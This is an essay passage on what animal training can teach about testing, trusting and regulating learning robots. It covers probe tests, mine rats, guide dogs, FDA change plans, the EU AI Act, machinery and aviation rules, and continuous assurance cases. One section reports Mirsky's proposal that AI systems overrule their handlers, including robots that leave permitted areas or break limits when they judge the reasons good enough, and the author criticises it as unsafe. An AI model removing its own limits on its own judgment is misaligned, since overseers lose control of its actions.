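A blind test can show that an animal isn't reading its handler, but not which feature of the target it has learned. City Security Magazine's *Explosives Detection Dogs … Capability or Liability?* warns that many explosives smell so faint that trainers can accidentally teach a dog the odour of the packaging, the place where the sample was stored or the person who handled it. A dog that had learned the packaging would do well in every test that used the same packaging.

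In a probe test, the experimenter changes one cue, keeps the rest the same and watches what the animal does. Pfungst ran one when he changed the questioner. In the water maze, which Richard Morris developed for rats around 1980, a rat swims in cloudy water until it finds a platform hidden just below the surface. After some days of training, the experimenter takes the platform away. If the rat mostly searches the part of the pool where the platform used to be, it has learned a location. If it swims at random, it had probably been finding the platform by chance.

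The courtyard robot needs this kind of test because it might have learned to avoid dark stone, when its designers wanted it to avoid slippery stone.

| Stone | A robot that avoids slippery stone | A robot that avoids dark stone |
|---|---|---|
| Dark and wet | Goes round | Goes round |
| Pale and dry | Crosses | Crosses |
| Pale, with clear ice | Goes round | Crosses |
| Dark but dry | Crosses | Goes round |

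A whole autumn of crossings covers only the first two rows, where both robots behave the same way. Either of the other two rows would tell them apart, and one can be tested safely, without ice. The engineers can paint some dry stones dark in July and see whether the robot avoids them.

Probe tests also show how much performance drops outside the training setting. *Utilizing Odor-Adsorbed Filter Papers for Detection Canine Training* describes dogs that learned to find fire ants from scented paper. They identified between 96 and 100 percent of prepared samples. In a double-blind test on samples from cable culverts at an airport, dogs identified 87.5 percent and responded falsely to 7.8 percent.

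Matthew Crosby, Lucy Cheke and colleagues brought probe tests to AI with the Animal-AI environment, which they first used for a competition in 2019. An AI agent moves around a simulated arena looking for food, and the tasks adapt experiments from research on animals. Competitors could train their agents however they liked but didn't see the test tasks. In one kind of task, the food is behind a transparent barrier, so the agent has to move away from the food to reach it. In another, the food goes out of sight and the agent has to act as though it still exists. An agent that has learned only to head for visible food will do well in an open arena but fail both kinds of task.

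Researchers later gave some of the tasks to children aged six to ten. The children did about as well as the competition's agents at simple navigation, but much better at detours and hidden objects. Those agents are old now, so we can't infer much about current systems from the comparison. I think the method is still more useful than the scores, because a failure on one of these tasks points to something specific the agent hasn't learned.

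Someone still has to think of a rival explanation before they can test it. The 1904 commission watched the same horse as Pfungst but didn't think of his explanation. Probes also change the animal, because it will stop giving a correct response that keeps going unrewarded. Machines are easier to test in this respect. Engineers can copy a robot's policy, run the probe on the copy and delete it, so the working robot learns nothing from the test.

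### Keeping a trained animal reliable

Animals keep learning while they work, but a handler can't safely reward a mine-detection rat in a real minefield. When the rat scratches at the ground to signal a mine, nobody yet knows whether it is right, and rewarding every signal would train it to give false ones. Any robot learning in an open environment would have the same problem.

When experimenters stopped feeding mine-detection rats for correct responses, the rats responded less and less, and on average their accuracy had clearly dropped within three days. They recovered after about four days of normal rewards. APOPO therefore gives its rats regular practice on a plot near the minefield, where it has buried inactive mines in known places and can reward correct responses.

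A robot that keeps learning could work the same way. Out in the courtyard, its fall sensor may be wearing out and the people it annoys may not complain. On a small test course, engineers know the right answers and can check the equipment. They could let the robot learn only there, or at least have it repeat the course each morning and compare the result with the day before. If it learned only on the course, its reward would be right, but it would learn more slowly and no longer learn directly from the film crew's cables.

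The rules for dogs also account for skill fading. A UK explosives dog team must train for at least 100 hours a year and pass the full test again every twelve months, with an assessor who hasn't trained it in the past month. If the handler is away for more than 90 days, the pair must qualify as though it were new. Supervisors must withdraw a team's licence whenever its standard drops. Handlers record false alarms separately from alerts to harmless things that smell like explosives, since only the false alarms are a fault in the dog. A robot's log could likewise separate wrong stops from stops that were right given what the cameras showed.

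### The handler as a model for the user

People rely on animals they can't fully predict, so several researchers have asked whether people could learn to rely on robots in the same way. Billings, Schaefer and colleagues (2012) reviewed the evidence in *Human-Animal Trust as an Analog for Human-Robot Trust*, written for the US Army Research Laboratory. They found that trust in an animal depends on some of the same things as trust in a robot, including how predictable it is, how well it performs, and the person's experience and training. Trusting an animal also requires people to trust their own reading of it. As an example of how this can go wrong, the review cites the killer whale that killed its trainer in 2010, after years of daily contact with people.

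Billings and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence behind the review is thin. They found that 22 of 166 items dealt with trust between people and animals. These were mostly about pets and horses, and many were theoretical or mentioned trust only in passing.

*Human-Animal Teams As An Analog For Future Human-Robot Teams* (Phillips, Ososky and colleagues, 2012) describes a range of things animals do in teams that could inform the design of the next generation of robots. *Human-Animal Teaming as a Model for Human-AI-Robot Teaming* adds that most people know animals better than robots, so they find it easier to recognise an animal's limits. People may have more accurate expectations of a robot if its design draws on that knowledge, but such a design could also mislead them. Billings and colleagues cite research in which people judged what a robot could do by its looks, regardless of its actual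 abilities. People may assume that a four-legged robot that looks like a dog will notice a child behind it, as a dog would.

Wood (2026) argues in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that when the stakes are high and nobody can see inside an AI system, the people who work with it should think of themselves as its handlers instead of its users. He writes mainly about soldiers, and his model is the handler of an assault dog. Unlike someone using a tool, a handler expects the dog to go wrong sometimes and watches for the signs.

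Wood borrows a distinction from the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who studied what people mean by words for trust. Performance trust is the belief that something is capable and reliable, while moral trust is the belief that it is ethical and sincere. Wood imagines a weapon system that deserves only performance trust because it finds and hits enemy vehicles every time, whether or not civilians are nearby. A system that held back when civilians were close would hit fewer vehicles and so look less reliable, but it would deserve more moral trust.

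This distinction is also useful outside war. A courtyard robot that always arrives on time earns performance trust from the people waiting for their parcels, but it gives pedestrians who jump out of its way no reason for moral trust. Wood thinks consistent restraint could earn an AI system something like ethical trust, but doubts that a machine can be sincere. A dog's affection for its handler is real, and people may see a programmed imitation of it as a trick.

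Wood's most debatable claim is that trust depends more on familiarity than on understanding. He points out that people trust their own pets more than an animal psychologist would, even though the psychologist better understands why animals behave as they do. He wants handlers to be present while developers train the system, to try to break it themselves, and to help repair it, so that they learn to sense when it is about to fail.

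But the owner's trust in the pet may be misplaced. Wood concedes in a footnote that familiarity doesn't always make owners better at predicting their animals. The handlers in Lit and colleagues' experiment knew their dogs well and still reported 225 scents that weren't there. I don't think this defeats Wood's proposal, because handlers who have watched a system fail in training surely know more than someone who has only read the manual. But their instincts need testing too. They could watch recordings of the robot's attempts, stop each one before the end and predict whether it will fail. If they do no better than strangers, their confidence in their feel for the robot is unfounded.

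### Refusing an unsafe command

Handlers sometimes make the mistake themselves. A blind person may tell a guide dog to go forward when a quiet car is coming, and the school has trained the dog to stay put. This is known as intelligent disobedience. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that AI systems which work with people need the same ability, and describes it in five steps:

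1. The system has standing goals, such as keeping its handler safe.
2. It works out what the handler wants right now.
3. It infers how the handler plans to get there.
4. It checks whether that plan conflicts with any of the goals.
5. If there is a conflict, it asks a question, suggests another plan or, if necessary, refuses.

The third step makes this more than a shield, which checks one action at a time against fixed limits. In Mirsky's example, a guide robot could safely take the next turn its handler asks for, but the route leads to a crossing the handler can't manage. A shield wouldn't intervene until they reached the kerb, whereas a robot that has inferred the plan can suggest another route straight away.

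Mirsky sorts disobedience by how much autonomy the system has, on a scale with five levels above no autonomy. A guide dog that refuses to step into the road is at the second level, and one that pulls its handler around an obstacle is at the third. At the fourth, a warehouse robot might leave its permitted area to carry explosive materials away from a fire, and a driverless car might break the speed limit because a passenger is gravely ill.

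These proposals differ greatly in safety. The dog's refusal makes the pair do less, and standing still on a pavement is usually safe. The fourth level lets a learned policy remove its own limits when it judges the reasons good enough, which would undo the guarantee that comes from keeping those limits outside the network. A robot that mistook steam for smoke would leave its fenced area when there was no fire. Mirsky accepts that an ability to override instructions could be turned against a system's own safeguards, and suggests starting with fully cooperative settings, clear boundaries and human designers who keep ultimate control. She says examples at the fourth level and above are still uncommon.

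Even simple refusal is hard to get right, because unsafe commands are rare. Suppose 20 commands in 10,000 are dangerous, and a guide robot refuses all of those and 2 percent of the safe ones. Only about one in eleven of its 220 or so refusals will be correct, and its handler will soon learn to insist when it refuses. A test of refusal has to count both the dangerous commands the robot obeys and the safe ones it refuses. Whoever gives the commands shouldn't know which ones are dangerous, because the robot might learn to respond to hesitation in the person's voice, much as Hans responded to his questioners' cues.

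### What a software update changes

Trainers can learn a lot about a dog from a short test because people have lived with dogs for well over ten thousand years and know how they behave. If a dog searches four places well, its trainers can reasonably expect it to cope with a fifth, and they know that heat, tiredness or fear might put it off. The four searches alone would not justify those conclusions. A new robot policy has no such background, and it may fail in ways no animal would. Applying the animals' pass marks to robots would therefore give false confidence. A robot needs many more trials, and more kinds of test, to justify the same level of confidence.

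Trained dogs change one at a time and usually over weeks, while an update can replace the policy in every robot overnight. Wood lists this kind of shared failure first among the differences between animals and AI, since one networked mistake can spread to a large number of machines. A handler's feel for the old version may then do more harm than good, because the handler still trusts it. Shared updates also make faults easier to fix. In *War Elephants*, Feldman, Dant and Dreany (2024) recount that when Antigonus Gonatas besieged Megara in 266 BC, the defenders set pigs alight and drove them at his elephants, which panicked and ran. Afterwards he had to keep pigs among his elephants to get the elephants used to them. A company that finds such a fault can correct every copy at once, provided that the correction doesn't break something else.

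How much of the handler's practice carries over depends on whether copies of a robot stay the same. *Birds of a Different Feather Flock Together* (Cohen, Grimm and colleagues, 2025) notes that airport dog handlers often work only with particular dogs, whereas X-ray operators rotate between machines. Identical robots that have stopped learning are more like the X-ray machines, so an operator who has qualified on one version could reasonably work with any copy of it. Robots that each keep learning at their own site are more like the dogs, so the UK rule makes sense for them, and the person and the particular robot should qualify as a pair. In both cases, a substantial update should end the qualification, as a change of dog does.

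Responsibility is the hardest thing to carry over from animals to machines. Feldman and colleagues point to an old legal principle that owners or handlers are responsible for injuries caused by an animal they know is dangerous. Wood wants the same clarity for AI, with the handler responsible for what a system does because the handler decides when to let it act on its own. This is attractive because it gives a specific person a reason to refuse permission.

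Holding a handler responsible for what a robot does is fair only if the handler has as much control as a dog handler. Under the UK scheme, nobody may be part of more than two accredited teams, and the handler is present and can call the dog away. A robot's operator might be watching thirty screens, and a company the operator has never dealt with might have changed the robot's policy the night before. Mirsky adds that responsibility becomes more complicated when a system can overrule the person. Wood argues that handlers should have a say in retraining. If they don't, it would be more reasonable to hold them responsible for where and when they used the robot, and the company for what its update changed. The company could also be required to tell handlers, before the robot next moves, that it has changed since they trained with it.

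## What regulators accept as evidence for systems that change

Most products get approval once, for a fixed design, and need a new one only if the design changes enough. Regulators of medical devices, machinery and aircraft set different thresholds for how much change is enough. A robot that retrains every week would need a new approval every week under a strict threshold and none under a loose one. An explosives dog in the UK, by contrast, must pass its full test again every twelve months, whether or not anyone thinks it has changed.

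### Change plans for medical devices

In the United States, a company normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress created an exception by letting the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Changes that follow the plan need no new application.

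The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI software, which it issued in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, asks for three things:

- A description of the planned changes, such as retraining on images from a new model of scanner. It has to state whether the device will update automatically and whether every copy will change in the same way.
- A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing the new version and releasing it, with the pass marks fixed in advance.
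- An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes in combination.

The FDA therefore approves the test before anyone knows the result. If a new version passes, the company can release it without further approval. Changes outside the plan, and generally changes to the plan itself, fall under the ordinary rules. The law also requires the device to be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a company can't win approval for a poor device by promising that it will improve.

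In February 2020 the FDA authorised software that guides people without specialist training in taking ultrasound images of the heart, together with the maker's plan for modifying it. Congress later wrote this kind of authorisation into law.

The guidance allows for devices that keep learning while in use. But a device that updates itself at each hospital would presumably have to run the protocol's tests there too, on new cases with known correct answers.

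### The AI Act's exception for continuing learners

The EU's 2024 AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI that serves as a safety component in many regulated products. Before selling such a system, the provider has to show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

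Systems that continue to learn get an exception similar to the FDA's. Changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider "pre-determined" them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Under Recital 128, in the Act's explanatory preamble, the provider must also have assessed those changes at that time.

It is unclear what it means to predetermine the changes in a neural network. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues write that they know of no technique for calculating in advance how far a given amount of further training would change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon. Almost no deep network qualifies for the exception if the provider has to predict the new behaviour,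 but many could if the provider only has to set limits and tests that every update must pass, as in an FDA plan. The second reading seems more sensible, since the first would leave the exception with almost nothing to cover. But CERRE, a Brussels policy centre, reports in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that the EU's AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

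Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become part of its later training data. Suppose a warehouse robot passes any parcel it expects to drop to a human colleague. It collects rollouts only on parcels it already handles well, so its success rate looks excellent but it doesn't improve on the parcels it hands over. The provider could reduce the problem by making the robot attempt a random sample of difficult parcels under supervision.

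The Act also requires providers to monitor their systems after sale. Recital 155 calls this key to promptly addressing risks from systems that keep learning.

None of the high-risk requirements applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The requirements were postponed partly because the technical standards were late.

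### Machinery with "self-evolving behaviour"

Robot arms and driverless forklifts fall mainly under a different law, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, with no transition period, according to the law firm Gowling WLG's briefing *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026).

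The regulation has rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The maker's risk assessment must include hazards that the maker can foresee from the way the machine is meant to evolve. The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space as it evolves, and people must be able to correct it at any time. The maker sets the limits of the safety functions, and learning may not change settings in ways that could create a hazard. Software that performs a safety function must also record data about its safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year.

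A notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised to check products, has to assess any self-evolving part that performs a safety function, such as stopping the machine when someone comes near. Makers can assess most other machinery themselves.

It's unclear how far these rules cover a frozen network, one that no longer changes after training. Gowling WLG's lawyers read them as requiring independent certification for any machinery that uses machine learning for safety functions. But the wording is narrower, and a network frozen after training in a laboratory is arguably not self-evolving. On this narrower reading, a manufacturer could avoid independent assessment of a learned emergency brake by freezing its network, even though the brake could still fail to recognise a person.

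The Digital Omnibus took machinery out of the AI Act's high-risk regime and requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an online guide to the change, describes the protection as relocated rather than dropped. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* argues that this leaves a gap until 2028. Its hypothetical example is a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault.

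That complaint is partly right. The Machinery Regulation will require records from software that performs safety functions, and independent assessment if that software is self-evolving. But it has no equivalent of the AI Act's rules on training data, and it is unclear whether the brake would need independent assessment, since its software is frozen.

The AI Act provisions that the Commission must carry over cover technical requirements, quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports, but not Article 43, which contains the exception for predetermined changes. The Machinery Regulation's own test for a substantial modification will therefore presumably still determine when a machine needs a new assessment. This test is harder to trigger because the maker must not have planned the change, the change must create a hazard or increase a risk, and the machine must need further protection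 as a result, such as new guards that require changes to its safety controls.

### One weekly update under two sets of rules

Suppose a company sells a warehouse arm that picks up boxes. Its grasping policy retrains every week on the latest rollouts, and a separate laser scanner with a fixed program stops the arm when anyone comes within a metre. The company also sells a surgical arm in the United States that holds tissue out of the surgeon's way. The surgical arm uses the same learning method, and a fixed program limits its force.

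| This week's update | Warehouse arm under the Machinery Regulation | Surgical arm under an FDA change plan |
|---|---|---|
| Improves the grip and passes all the company's tests | No new assessment, if the maker planned for such updates | No new application |
| Improves the grip on average but fails one test | The regulation sets no pass mark for grasping, so the maker decides and is responsible for the result | The company can't release it under the plan |
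| Adds a riskier behaviour, such as lifting two boxes at once or holding an organ the plan doesn't mention | New assessment, if the maker hadn't planned for it and the arm needs new protective devices that change its safety controls | New application |
| Replaces the fixed safety program with one that keeps learning | Assessment by a notified body | New application |

The third row is the hardest to apply to the warehouse arm. An arm carrying two boxes is heavier and takes longer to stop, so the scanner's one-metre zone may now be too small. Nobody changed the scanner or its program, and the grasping policy isn't a safety function. The company will find out whether the zone is too small only if it measures stopping times after the update.

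The surgical arm's rule is easier to apply because the plan lists what may change. Applying it also depends on the company's judgement, since the FDA doesn't see each update before release. If the company sold the arm in Europe, the AI Act's high-risk rules would apply from August 2028, because the Digital Omnibus left medical devices under them.

### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" AI, which is frozen, from "learning" AI, which continues to learn. The FAA plans to proceed in small steps, starting with low-risk uses, and expects the two kinds to need different methods of assurance. Engineers can test a learned system before it flies and control its versions like those of other software, but a learning system would need assurance throughout its operation.

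The 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers only networks whose training ends before approval and leaves learning in flight for later. In November 2025 EASA published its first formal proposal for guidance on trustworthy AI in aviation, and it took comments until February 2026.

Engineers develop conventional aviation software in a V-shaped process, working down from requirements to code and then up through matching tests. EASA adds a second V for the learning, which makes a W. Engineers check the data and the trained model, then check the model again once it is running on the aircraft's hardware. Christensen and colleagues say EASA wants, among other things, a numerical limit on how much worse the model may do on new data than in training, and evidence that its behaviour is stable throughout its intended conditions. They also say test results alone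 can't satisfy EASA.

According to the same paper, engineers have shown that machine learning can fit the conventional process for a few uses, such as recognising runway signs, up to the middle of aviation's five levels of criticality. Above that level, the standard methods aren't enough. A network that retrained every week would have to repeat part of the W every week. The X-62A's engineers loaded newly trained agents overnight, but only on an experimental aircraft with a safety pilot.

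The Digital Omnibus adds the same paragraph to seven articles of EU aviation law. Under that paragraph, the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. The Omnibus doesn't put aircraft under the Act's high-risk regime.

### Assurance cases kept up to date in use

Engineers usually write an assurance case for one design. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that an AI system's owner may not control when the system changes, because another company can update the model inside it. After such an update, the system in use no longer matches the approved configuration.

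Several recent proposals keep the case open instead. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, describe the most detailed procedure among them:

1. Engineers label each claim that depends on something they can check only in use, and attach a run-time monitor to it.
2. If the monitor detects that an assumption has failed, the software marks the claim as reopened and attaches the log.
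3. Engineers trace which other claims relied on the same assumption, and sort them into valid, invalid and uncertain.
4. They plan new evidence for the invalid and uncertain claims, starting with the most safety-critical and taking account of the cost. A computer can rerun a cheap proof automatically, while people review the difficult cases.
5. When the new evidence is in, they close the claim, record a new version and adjust the monitor.

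For the warehouse arm, the claim would be that it comes to a stop before anyone can reach it. The scanner reacts in 0.1 seconds and the arm stops in another 0.4, during which a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres. The one-metre zone leaves 20 centimetres to spare. The claim assumes the stopping time doesn't increase much, so a monitor measures it at every routine stop and raises an alarm if it exceeds 0.5 seconds.

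Then the arm learns to lift two boxes at once, and its stopping time rises to 0.6 seconds. A person could now cover 1.12 metres before it stops. The monitor reopens the claim, and the arm should immediately switch to a lower speed, because correcting the argument may take days. The engineers can then limit the arm to one box or widen the zone to 1.3 metres. Either change addresses an update that might not have legally counted as a substantial modification.

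The monitor can't check an assumption that nobody wrote down, such as people walking rather than running. Someone running at 4 metres per second would reach the arm in a quarter of a second.

Abeywickrama and colleagues also attach a confidence score to each claim and reopen the claim when its score falls below a threshold, such as 0.95. There are several competing ways to calculate these scores, and a precise score may rest on a guess about how much a piece of evidence is worth. A direct limit on a measured quantity, such as the stopping time, is easier to defend.

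Few people have tried any of this on working machines. Abeywickrama and colleagues built only the design stage, for an imagined robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. In their design, the robot slows down when radiation passes one level and stops at a higher one, ignoring its operator's commands in both cases. Their software rewrites part of the assurance case when the calculated risks change, but engineers still have to link the results of the other proofs by hand. They have proposed but not built the stages that would monitor a working robot and repair the assurance case after an update.

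Lee and colleagues applied their templates to a real system, but that system evaluates government tenders and does not control anything physical. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how developers monitor, document and audit AI in use. Many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic conditions. The mechanisms rarely connected warnings from a running system to the evidence an auditor would need. Zheng and colleagues still list certification over a system's whole life as an open problem.

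### Too strict and too loose

Developers complain that the rules force them to freeze systems that would be safer if they kept learning. This is close to true in aviation, where EASA's concept paper offers no route to approval for systems that keep learning. The AI Act's postponement also discourages updates. Providers can keep selling a high-risk model that was on the market before the new dates without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as they don't significantly change its design. They therefore save money by leaving an old model alone, even if an update would make it safer.

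The complaint is weaker for medical devices and machinery. A company can retrain every week under an FDA plan if it can specify the changes and the tests, and the warehouse arm's grasping policy can change freely as long as the arm stays within its limits. These rules do exclude learning whose direction nobody can describe beforehand. That seems reasonable for a machine that works among people, until someone can show how to limit the harm.

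The opposite complaint is that a plan approved once can allow changes that nobody would have approved together. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one company's AI scores the risk of each operation, and another company's AI uses the score to set the sensitivity of the ward's alarms. The first company retrains its system within its plan, and the scores become more accurate. But the alarms were never tested with the new scores, and may miss patients who are getting worse. Neither system has had a substantial modification. The same could happen in a warehouse if one robot learned to put boxes down faster than the next could safely pick them up.

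Providers also have some choice over how broadly to define the first assessment, as CERRE notes, and a broad definition means fewer later changes count as substantial. CERRE's note is part of a series supported by companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in how regulators settle this. But its hospital example shows a weakness in the rule, one those companies might prefer to keep.

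Small losses can also add up. If a plan allows each weekly version to succeed up to half a percentage point less often than the one before, a system that starts at 98 percent could pass every test for a year and end at 72 percent. If the plan instead compared every version with the one the regulator approved, the success rate could never fall below 97.5 percent, apart from errors in the tests. American law already takes this approach when the FDA judges a new device by its similarity to an older one. The company may compare the new device only with the version the FDA cleared, not with versions changed later under a plan.

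Even a fixed comparison becomes less useful as the tests age. A plan could expire after a year, as a dog's accreditation does, so that someone outside the company has to examine the changed system.
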